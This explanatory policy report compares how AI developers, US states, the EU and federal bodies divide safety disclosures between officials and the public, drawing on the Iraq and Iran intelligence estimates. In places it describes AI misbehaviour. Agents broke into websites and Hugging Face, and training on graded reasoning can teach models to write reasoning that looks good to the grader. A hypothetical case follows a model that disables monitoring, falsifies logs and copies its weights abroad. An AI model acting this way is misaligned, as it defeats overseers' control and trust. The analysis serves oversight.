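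METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. With only that evidence, it would probably have disagreed. It agreed largely because of information from outside the report, including its own tests and the lack of any credible account of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of research during months of public use. It also said that Anthropic's summaries of the survey and the monitoring were generally consistent with what it saw in private, apart from the points it expected the company to fix. Anthropic left out the details that would have shown readers how little the survey could prove, but it does not seem to have hidden a frightening result.

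### The incident missing from the August report

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the scope and transparency of its redactions, and Claude's review of its misalignment assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave a copy of its Claude Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew.

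Claude called the draft candid and largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the alignment of the company's models. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Such a version might have described the type of behaviour, how staff noticed it and how serious they thought it was.

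Anthropic printed this criticism and two others and called all three fair, but it still left the incident out of the report. The other two criticisms were that part of the assessment was more reassuring than the full record supported, and that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed. The company said that it would have been worthwhile to address those two in more detail if it had had more time.

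Claude was judging its own developer's account of Claude models, a conflict of interest that it pointed out itself. The review took only 24 minutes, so the absence of further complaints is weak evidence that nothing else was wrong. The complaint Claude did make is more credible because it went against Anthropic's interest and Anthropic accepted it. The public also learned from the complaint that a reader of the full record considered the missing material important, which an ordinary redaction notice does not reveal.

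In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) took Anthropic's 186-page report as moderately good news, provided that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. Anthropic had volunteered some embarrassing failures. For example, it had accidentally exposed models' written reasoning to the grading process during training, in 5.1% of episodes for one model. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. A company that only wanted to protect its reputation would probably have redacted that first. But Anthropic described the failures in the report as a "representative sample", so readers don't know how many others there were. The report also redacted one incident, which Mowshowitz worried might be worse than the published ones.

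The August report also revealed an omission that Anthropic had not known about in February. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it revised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low" because the earlier report had not considered these platforms. Even an unredacted copy of that report would not have revealed the gap. Anthropic added that the discovery made other unknown problems of this kind more likely.

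### Outside checks on the August report

The Next Web and thezvi noted that the trust had not requested an outside review of the August report, but METR did a relatively lightweight review of the misalignment section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their review appeared on 20 October, 67 days after the public report.

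Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Anthropic had a similar veto over METR's spring review of the automated-research section and didn't use it either. These terms give reviewers less freedom to publish than the policy does for a full external review, in which they can publish anything that isn't confidential. METR wants the company to be able to redact future reviews but not veto them, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected later reviews to have different terms.

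Questions from outsiders can also reveal omissions that a developer has not flagged. In the summer, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real websites during cybersecurity tests. Rep. Casar's office (2026), in the US House of Representatives, wrote to the company in September with questions it had not fully answered. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, and the office asked which period and models these covered and whether the company could now affirm that there were no other incidents. It also asked what instructions the models had received and what their reasoning showed. Some of those instructions might help an attacker, but the dates and model names probably would not.

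### Other developers

Anthropic says it publishes its failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. When the August report came out, The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Those rivals would include OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Thezvi thought the closest thing from OpenAI would be its full account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but OpenAI had yet to publish it. Such an account explains one failure after the public has heard of it, while a regular risk report has to cover every major threat, including those that have not yet caused trouble.

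This difference makes it misleading to compare developers by counting redactions. Anthropic's are visible because it publishes a long document and marks the gaps. A company that released a two-page summary would have no redactions, even if it had withheld nearly all of its evidence. It is more informative to check whether another developer has publicly addressed each topic that Anthropic's policy requires, such as test results, the state of the safeguards and departures from past promises.

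## What does the law send to officials and what to the public?

Anthropic wrote its own redaction policy and can change it, but legislatures have begun to set minimum rules for what every large developer must publish and what it must tell the authorities in confidence. California's law is in force, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's applies to powerful models on sale there. Illinois has also enacted one, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements and has not published the terms of all of them.

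### California

Most of the duties in California's Senate Bill 53 fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each of these companies must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

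When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. An analysis for the California State Assembly pointed out that the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures, so a company could probably comply with a paragraph on each.

However, the paragraph must not mislead, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are made reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A company would risk this penalty if it announced "no signs of danger" after its tests had found some, but probably not if it only left out the sample size.

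The company also makes its own redactions. It must describe and justify them where it can, but no official approves them in advance, and nobody in government automatically receives the full version. The company must keep the text it removes for five years, which mainly preserves evidence for a later investigation.

Officials also receive documents that the public doesn't see. The ones they receive most regularly cover models that a company uses internally. A company must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to a third party, and until then the public has only the general framework. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, explains that this period matters because developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke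 into Hugging Face in July were copies of an unreleased research model.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, each large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office may show these summaries only to staff with a specific need to know. Even these officials receive only the company's own summary, while the company keeps the full assessment.

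Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition is narrow and covers four kinds of event:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone
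- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this.

The law would not require a report if someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet hurt anyone with them.

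Members of the public cannot use a public-records request to obtain incident reports, the internal-use summaries or reports from employees who raise an alarm. Legislators justified this exemption by saying that such documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold some passages, but the exemption applies to the whole document, so the office need not release even the harmless pages.

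From January 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report, anonymised and aggregated, on the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general will produce a similar report on employees' warnings. Because so few companies are above the revenue threshold, it will be hard to make these reports both detailed and anonymous. If the office receives two incident reports in a year, almost any useful description of either could identify the company, so the safe course would be to publish little more than the number of reports.

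### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Much of the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows California's law almost word for word. Both laws have the same thresholds, published documents, grounds for redaction and duty to describe each redaction. New York's main changes are to the part of the law that deals with officials.

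Developers in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. They also send the state summaries on internal use every three months, unless it agrees to another schedule. The state office may share these summaries and the incident reports with other government bodies. California's provision on sharing covers incident reports and employees' warnings but doesn't mention internal-use summaries. Narayan proposes that New York use its sharing power to send confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already have. This would let more officials read the reports but wouldn't give the public any more information.

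If the federal government adopts an equally strict reporting rule, both states can let developers follow it instead of the state's own. New York would still require developers to send the state a copy of each incident report at the same time as they send it to federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so its emergency office could stop receiving incident reports.

New York's act also allows for more publication in the future. The state's office can write rules, and the act expressly allows it to consider new reporting or publication requirements, including for information after a critical incident. In its annual report, due from January 2028, the office may add anything it considers relevant to the safety of these models. California's emergency office has no comparable general power under Senate Bill 53. It is hard to predict whether New York's officials will use their powers,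 since the same confidentiality limits apply to the annual report.

New York's public-records exemption appears to cite the wrong section of the act. It refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. California's law has that duty in the section that corresponds to 1421, so the reference looks like a leftover from copying California's text. A court would probably read the exemption as legislators meant it.

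According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the office has opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January, and the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November. The office will publish a list of registered companies. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

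### The European Union

The EU's *AI Act* (2024) places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, has this risk. The developers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out these duties in more detail. Signing it is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. A company that doesn't sign, as Meta chose not to in 2025, has to show this by other means.

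A signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework and, for each model, a Safety and Security Model Report. In the report it explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, how it tested the model, what it found and which safeguards it uses. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators, along with random samples of test inputs and outputs that let officials interpret the results for themselves. The European restricted version is therefore much fuller than California's, where officials may never see test results beyond the company's summaries.

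For the public, signatories promise to publish summaries of the framework and the model report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries must include a high-level description of the test results and safeguards. Signatories can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

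The company is the first to judge whether publication is "necessary". It could argue that a public summary reduces no risk once the AI Office has the full report. But outside researchers may notice something that officials missed, and other developers can check their own models for the same fault. The AI Office can accept this reasoning, though the wording leaves room for dispute.

The Code also lacks the American duty to describe and justify each redaction. Since the Code is public, European readers know that a fuller report exists, but they may have no way to tell what kind of material the company removed or why. A company that sells one model on both continents will probably publish one document for both, and Europeans will then benefit from California's rule.

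Officials who receive the full report have a duty of confidentiality under Article 78 of the act, which protects trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion limits what a hacker could steal, but it could also leave a later inquiry dependent on the company's own copy. Outsiders can ask for Commission documents under a 2001 regulation on public access. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Unlike California's exemption, this test allows the public interest to be weighed against the company's.

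### The US federal government

In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had been renegotiated and were still in effect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the new agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release, and developers may provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

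Officials can therefore learn more about a model's raw abilities than California or New York requires any company to tell them. They can run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's account. By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, ExecutiveGov reported, some of them on models that nobody outside the companies could use. For an unreleased model, that total may be the only evidence of testing the public ever sees. Because the agreements are voluntary, a citizen can't point to a legal duty to publish the results, whereas a Californian can point to one when a company fails to publish a transparency report.

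Who sees the results may also have changed without any new rule. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Such an informal arrangement is hard for outsiders to examine, since there may be no document that sets out who receives what.

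A second federal arrangement is even more secretive. On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary framework for working with the developers of "covered frontier models", according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final. But it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start to use it, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later found that the framework was still unpublished. Keeping a test result secret can protect the public, but it is harder to see why the whole framework had to be secret, since officials could have withheld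 the sensitive metrics and published the rest, including who receives the results.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is different because its text is public. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Trump published it on 29 September with the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These steps should give auditors and directors more evidence, but they would do little for other readers unless someone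 also publishes the auditors' findings.

Federal contracts and legislation can also weaken the state laws. Senate Bill 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A contract that required secrecy about a model might therefore override California's publication rules for that model, although it isn't clear that the testing agreements count as contracts in this sense. Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan congressional discussion draft from June that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws.

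### The regimes compared

| Regime | What officials receive | What the company or government publishes | Who decides on redactions | Does the public learn that something is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Summaries of internal-use risk, usually quarterly; incident reports within 15 days | Framework; transparency report at release; state's aggregated annual report from 2027 | The company, on listed grounds | Yes for redactions in published documents; no for what a summary omits |
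| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | The same company documents; list of registered developers; state's annual report from 2028 | The company, on the same grounds | As in California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Framework and full model report, with test samples; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Summaries of both, when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The company | Readers know a full report exists; no duty to mark removals |
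| Federal testing agreements | Access to models before and after release, sometimes without safeguards | The existence of the agreements and a count of evaluations | No public rule | Only in general terms |
| White House testing framework | Undisclosed | An announcement that the framework exists | Undisclosed | Yes, because the document itself is missing |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; no public reporting rule comparable to the states' | The text, the signatories and some deadlines | No public rule | Not reliably |

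In the three regimes with binding law, the company first decides what the public version includes. California and New York are stricter about making companies disclose that they have removed text from published documents, while the EU requires companies to send officials far more material. No legislature has yet required both the European model report and the American redaction notice.

### One incident under three laws

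Suppose a large developer sells a model in California, New York and the EU, and also uses it to write code internally. On Monday 1 March 2027, staff discover that a copy of the model switched off part of the company's monitoring over the weekend. It wrote false log entries to hide this, then copied its own weights to a rented server abroad. Staff shut the server down within hours, and nobody is hurt. The company's safety team decides that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

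The company must report to New York's office first, by Thursday 4 March. The deception requires a report, though copying the weights would not have required one by itself, because it led to no death or injury. The reporting form must cover the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use, but the company doesn't have to attach the logs.

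The company next reports to the AI Office. Under the Code of Practice, it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights, so the report is due by 6 March. The company describes the chain of events, the model's part in them and its own response, as far as it knows them. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days after that.

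The company has until 16 March to report to California's emergency office, which receives much the same short account as New York. In both states the company may, but need not, amend its report as it learns more, so European officials could be the only ones to receive an explanation of why the model acted as it did.

The public might hear nothing about the incident all year, because both states exempt the reports from records requests and the Code does not require the company to announce an incident. In early 2028 the two annual reports would probably include it in an anonymous total. A reader who added the totals might count it twice, since neither state has to identify the incident. European readers could learn more if the company updates its model report and decides that a new public summary is necessary.

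The company can stay silent during those months, but it can't lie. Its chief executive could legally tell a journalist in June, "We don't comment on security matters." But if the chief executive said that no model had ever escaped the company's controls, the attorneys general of California and New York could both sue.

If the safety team had reasonably concluded on the first day that the deception did not *materially* increase catastrophic risk, the company would not have owed either state an incident report, but it would still have had to tell the AI Office about the copied weights. In California, an employee responsible for assessing such risks could send the attorney general a warning, also confidential, if they thought the team was wrong and had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the law or putting the public in serious danger.

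## What happened when intelligence estimates were summarised for the public?

The state laws on AI are too new for anyone to have compared what a developer told officials with what it told the public. Intelligence agencies have a longer record. In 2002, US officials rewrote the main conclusions of a secret estimate on Iraq for the public and left out many of the caveats. In 2007, they published the conclusions of an estimate on Iran almost word for word, and many readers still misunderstood them.

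### How agencies write an estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the US intelligence agencies' joint written judgment on a question, such as whether a country is building nuclear weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) explains how the agencies produce one. Administration officials, members of Congress or military commanders can request one. The National Intelligence Council, which works for all the agencies together, then puts one of its officers in charge, who sets out the questions to answer. An analyst writes a draft, specialists in each agency comment on it, and the agencies' representatives meet to agree on the text. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, describes the representatives going over the draft line by line, sometimes for several days.

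An agency that fails to persuade the others can record its dissent in a footnote. A board of agency heads, chaired by the director who leads the intelligence agencies, then approves the estimate. Board members can dissent from the director's findings but cannot outvote the director. The whole process typically takes three to six months.

A secret intelligence estimate opens with its key judgments, a short list of the main conclusions. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that many readers never get past them. When officials prepare a text for the public, they usually start from this list.

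### The Iraq white paper

In September 2002, Congress was debating military action against Iraq, but US intelligence agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Senator Richard Durbin asked for one on 9 September, along with an unclassified summary for the American public. According to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*, legislators wanted a public document they could refer to in the floor debate.

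The council finished the estimate in less than three weeks. Its officers took much of the language from existing papers, circulated a draft on 23 September and held one all-day meeting with the agencies' analysts. They skipped the usual panel of outside experts. The council's vice chairman later said that a panel would have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view. The board approved the estimate on 1 October, and three days later the Director of Central Intelligence, George Tenet, published the unclassified white paper. The white paper was 28 pages long, and the estimate was about 90.

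Most of the white paper came from an older draft, not from the estimate it appeared to summarise. A CIA analyst had begun the draft in May, after a senior CIA official attended a White House meeting. In September, the officer in charge decided that it needed proper key judgments, so the staff declassified those from the new estimate and put them at the front of the draft.

Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, published a July draft of the white paper and compared it with the final version. Much of the argument was identical, and the changes added charges against Iraq or sharpened them. Prados concluded that the administration was building public support for a war before the agencies had done their joint analysis, and that the CIA had adapted the paper to help. The dates support the first conclusion well, but the second is harder to establish. The Senate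 committee found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments. Prados responded by citing Paul Pillar, a former national intelligence officer, who said that successful political pressure is nearly always subtle and that few analysts would admit to giving in to it.

### What changed between the two texts

The Senate committee set the key judgments of the two documents side by side. These are some of the differences it found:

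| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" of chemical agents, probably including those four |
| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
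| Biological weapons programme | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Concealment | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts | "Baghdad hides large portions" of them |
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies see compelling evidence of a nuclear purpose; the Department of Energy thinks the tubes are probably not for that | "Most intelligence specialists" think the tubes are for enriching uranium; "some" think they are for conventional weapons |
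| Drone aircraft | Probably for delivering biological agents; Air Force intelligence disagrees in a footnote | Most analysts think it is probably for delivering biological agents |
| Means of biological attack | Bombs, missiles, aerial sprayers and covert operatives | The same list, followed by "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

Without the words "We assess", a member of the public who read that Baghdad had begun production would reasonably take it as something the CIA knew, though an experienced reader of intelligence might supply the missing words without thinking. The edit on concealment changed the meaning more. The analysts had described the limits of what they could see, and part of what they could not see might not have existed. The white paper presented it as something Iraq was definitely hiding.

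The public summary's entry on the stockpile kept the word "probably", so it still looked like a careful estimate. But it left out the agencies' admission that they had little to base the estimate on, and it replaced the range of 100 to 500 tons with "a few hundred", which sounds less like guesswork.

The handling of dissent was at least as damaging. The Department of Energy employed the government's nuclear experts, and Air Force intelligence had the main responsibility for technical analysis of drones. In both cases the agency that knew the subject best had disagreed, and the public could not tell. "Most" was also misleading about the argument over the tubes. The four agencies that analysed intelligence from every kind of source had split evenly, with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency on one side and the Department of Energy and the State Department on the other. The majority in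 the estimate came from counting two agencies that mainly collect intelligence.

The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) found that the white paper also omitted the sentence "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD program" and a box that gave the agencies' confidence in their main judgments.

Senator John D. Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, complained that the changes "broke all in one direction", towards more danger. That was a slight overstatement, because the Carnegie comparison also lists alarming material that the public never saw, including a judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. But nearly every change to the stated confidence made the agencies look more certain or more united than they were.

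### The officials' explanations

The officer in charge of the white paper told the committee that dropping "we judge" and "we assess" was purely a matter of style. In May, nobody had decided whose name would go on the paper, so the officer told the analyst to avoid "we" in case it ended up referring to nobody. The officer also thought the heading "key judgments" made clear that everything below it was a judgment.

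This may well be how it happened, but a writer can drop "we" and still express doubt. The committee found an unclassified paper from 1998 on the same subject that used "we" only once and was still full of phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably".

The council said it left out the names of dissenting agencies because it never revealed such disagreements in unclassified papers, where a foreign government could learn which cover story would be believed. If Iraq knew that an American agency thought the tubes were for rockets, it could publicly claim the same even if they were really for a nuclear programme. This worry is legitimate, but it does not fit this case well. The white paper already mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. Adding that these included the Department of Energy would have given Iraq very little new information,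 while telling American readers a great deal.

The officials had a better reason to omit the section on when Saddam Hussein might use his weapons. They had low confidence in it, and publishing it would have shown Saddam what they thought he was thinking. But without this section, the added phrase about the US homeland was seriously misleading, because the public read about the threat without its conditions. In the estimate, the agencies judged that Iraq would probably attempt attacks in the United States if the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge. According to a committee aide quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, neither Tenet nor the official who had overseen the estimate could explain who had added the phrase.

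Two senators who had read the estimate, Bob Graham and Carl Levin, noticed the gap and asked for more of the text to be made public. On 7 October, Tenet sent Graham a letter containing some of the missing judgments, including that Saddam would help terrorists attack the United States only as an "extreme step". The CIA released this three days after the white paper, so it could probably have included it there. On 9 October the agency refused to release any more of the estimate, and within days both houses voted to authorise war.

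### Faults in the estimate itself

The Senate committee concluded that the white paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. The committee criticised the classified estimate more broadly, finding that most of its major key judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it.

The most important example is the sentence "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", which was the same in both documents. The intelligence showed that Iraq had the technical ability to make such weapons, was trying to buy materials it could have used to make them, and had never fully accounted for its old stocks. Analysts could reasonably suspect that Iraq still had some weapons, but they did not have enough information to state this as fact. A CIA specialist in biological weapons told the committee that the sentence should have included caveats that were in the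 body of the estimate.

The caveats had therefore been disappearing before the estimate was summarised for the public. Analysts overstated the raw reports when they wrote the estimate, its key judgments were firmer than its main text, and the white paper was firmer still. The committee also described a "layering" effect, in which analysts built one assessment on another without carrying the earlier uncertainty forward. For instance, their estimate of the chemical stockpile rested largely on an earlier judgment that Iraq might have been moving chemical munitions. Kerr (2004), in *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence*, explains that that judgment depended on sightings of tanker trucks, which could have been there to decontaminate spills or fight fires.

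Haste explains only part of this. Several analysts said that with more time they would have worded the key judgments more carefully. One State Department analyst disagreed with the judgment on drones but did not join the Air Force's footnote, probably because of the rush. Most analysts said more time would not have changed their basic conclusions. The committee put more weight on a shared assumption that Iraq had active programmes. Analysts tended to treat sources who denied this as lying or ignorant, and took the lack of clear evidence as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding the programmes.

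Even a faithful white paper would therefore have said, wrongly, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. It would also have said that the agencies had little specific information and that the government's own nuclear experts rejected the best-known evidence. Readers could not have worked out the truth from this, but they would have had good reasons to ask for more evidence before a war.

People with access to the full estimate were better placed to judge the doubts, though it gave them the same wrong answer and few legislators had read all of it. John McLaughlin, then acting head of the CIA, conceded in 2004 that the key judgments had lacked qualifiers, but argued that anyone who read the whole estimate would have found plenty to debate.

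The public could first compare the texts in July 2003, four months after the invasion, when the White House released the classified key judgments during a dispute over another claim about Iraq. But the copy of the estimate that the CIA released in June 2004 had text on only 14 of its 93 pages, according to the National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004). In the Senate committee's report, the discussion beneath the conclusions about the white paper was at first blacked out, because the committee had withheld those pages from the CIA's censors until publication day to keep the agency from responding first.

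### The British dossier

Britain had a similar failure at almost the same time. On 24 September 2002, Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, written by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers. Prados compared it with a draft from 20 June and found that, as with the American paper, the final text was more alarming than the draft.

In July 2004, an official review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found that the dossier did not make the committee's warnings about the limits of its intelligence clear enough, and that readers could have thought the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was. The best-known case was the claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The dossier did not explain that this was thought to refer to short-range battlefield munitions, so readers could easily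 imagine missiles aimed at distant cities.

Butler also thought that publishing the dossier in the committee's name had led people to rely on the intelligence more than it justified. The American officer had removed "we" because the white paper might have no named author. In London, naming the committee was part of the problem, because its reputation for careful secret assessments gave credibility to a document meant to persuade.

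### The Iran estimate of 2007

After Iraq, the National Intelligence Council changed how it wrote estimates. It required the agencies that collect intelligence to formally review their own sources, began showing disagreements in the key judgments, and added a box explaining its vocabulary. "Probably" means a better than even chance, while "low confidence" means that the evidence is questionable or too fragmentary for solid conclusions. The two can appear together, so the agencies could assess "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some material usable in a weapon. This could baffle a reader who doesn't know the system. According to the National Intelligence University, the 2007 directive that required analysts to state their confidence did not define the levels, and even the agencies have applied them inconsistently.

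By these standards, the key judgments in the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007) were very good. They gave a confidence level for almost every claim. They named the State Department's intelligence bureau as the agency that thought Iran was unlikely to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon before 2013. A table at the end showed how the conclusions differed from those of 2005.

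The trouble came from the first half of the opening sentence, where the council judged "with high confidence" that in autumn 2003 Iran had "halted its nuclear weapons program". In the second half, it added that Iran was at least keeping the option open. In a footnote, the council defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and any secret uranium conversion or enrichment, but not Iran's declared civil enrichment.

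That exclusion mattered because a country needs enriched uranium or plutonium to make a bomb, and the centrifuges that make fuel for power stations can also make material for weapons. The UN Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006 for refusing to stop its declared enrichment. The headline finding therefore did not cover the activity that most worried the United States. The agencies also still thought that Iran could probably have enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb some time between 2010 and 2015, almost the same as their earlier estimate.

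Most people remembered only the first clause. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory", and critics of President Bush accused the administration of exaggerating another threat. Bush found that support for new sanctions faded in Europe, Russia and China. This was odd, since the agencies had concluded that international pressure was the main reason for the halt.

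Opponents of the estimate had a point when they complained that the council had buried its narrow definition in a footnote, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* put it. Mike McConnell, Director of National Intelligence at the time, later made a similar admission while blaming the press for misreading the text. In Iran Watch's *Media Roundtable with National Intelligence Director Mike McConnell (Excerpts)* (2009), he insisted that the estimate had reported only a halt to warhead design. But the published sentence referred to the whole "nuclear weapons program", which the footnote defined to include secret enrichment as well. Journalists who reported that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme were quoting the estimate correctly, but they missed how little that meant for the overall danger.

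### Why the wording could not be changed

The council had written the key judgments for senior officials who already knew that Iran was enriching uranium. It made sense to begin with what was new for those readers, and the council's revised standards encouraged it to highlight changed assessments. The key judgments never stated outright that the supply of nuclear material, not the design of the warhead, would determine how soon Iran could have a bomb. Treverton argues that readers who didn't know about the enrichment needed to learn this first.

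The board that approved the estimate on 27 November explicitly decided against publishing it. Bush was briefed the next day and decided over the weekend to release the key judgments. The administration had cited the 2005 conclusions in public for years, so keeping quiet about the change would have looked dishonest, and Vice President Dick Cheney thought the news would get out anyway. The key judgments were published on Monday 3 December.

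By then it was too late to add an explanation. McConnell said that any change to the key judgments would have brought accusations of manipulation that "would go on forever". Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, also felt unable to change them, because Congress had the classified version and would compare the two. After the white paper, officials were so afraid of appearing to doctor a summary that they published one they knew was written for different readers.

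They could have avoided this by planning for publication from the start. FAS, a research group that follows government secrecy, pointed out that Congress had asked for an unclassified summary when it requested the estimate the year before.

Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council, has defended the conclusions ever since, and later intelligence has supported them. But in an interview (Fingar and Bruno, *Fingar*), he conceded that the council would have framed the key judgments differently if it had expected to release them. It would have kept the same judgments but added an introduction explaining that Iran had stopped only the work on the weapon itself and was still producing nuclear material and developing missiles. He also objected that people were judging a 140-page study with nearly 1,500 source notes by a two-and-a-half-page summary.

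Arms Control Wonk's *Fingar on the 2007 Iran NIE* (2009) quotes Fingar as saying that policymakers were meant to learn from the estimate that they did not have much time but seemed to have a diplomatic option. Few members of the public could have found that message in the published text. Fingar added that the White House had ordered the release and then declined to take responsibility for it, which left some critics believing that the agencies had published the estimate to constrain the president.

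### Current US policy

The Iran release broke a policy that was less than six weeks old. On 24 October 2007, McConnell had told the agencies that key judgments "should not be declassified" and that analysts should not write them with publication in mind. Aftergood (2007), in *DNI Discourages Declassification of Intel Estimates*, quotes the main reason, the danger that analysts would "adopt less bold approaches" if they expected the public to read their work. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who advised the CIA on declassification, agreed, saying it was hard to write a summary without wondering how a sentence would look in the *New York Times*. Michael Tanji, an intelligence veteran who had worked on several estimates, replied that public opinion played no part in writing them.

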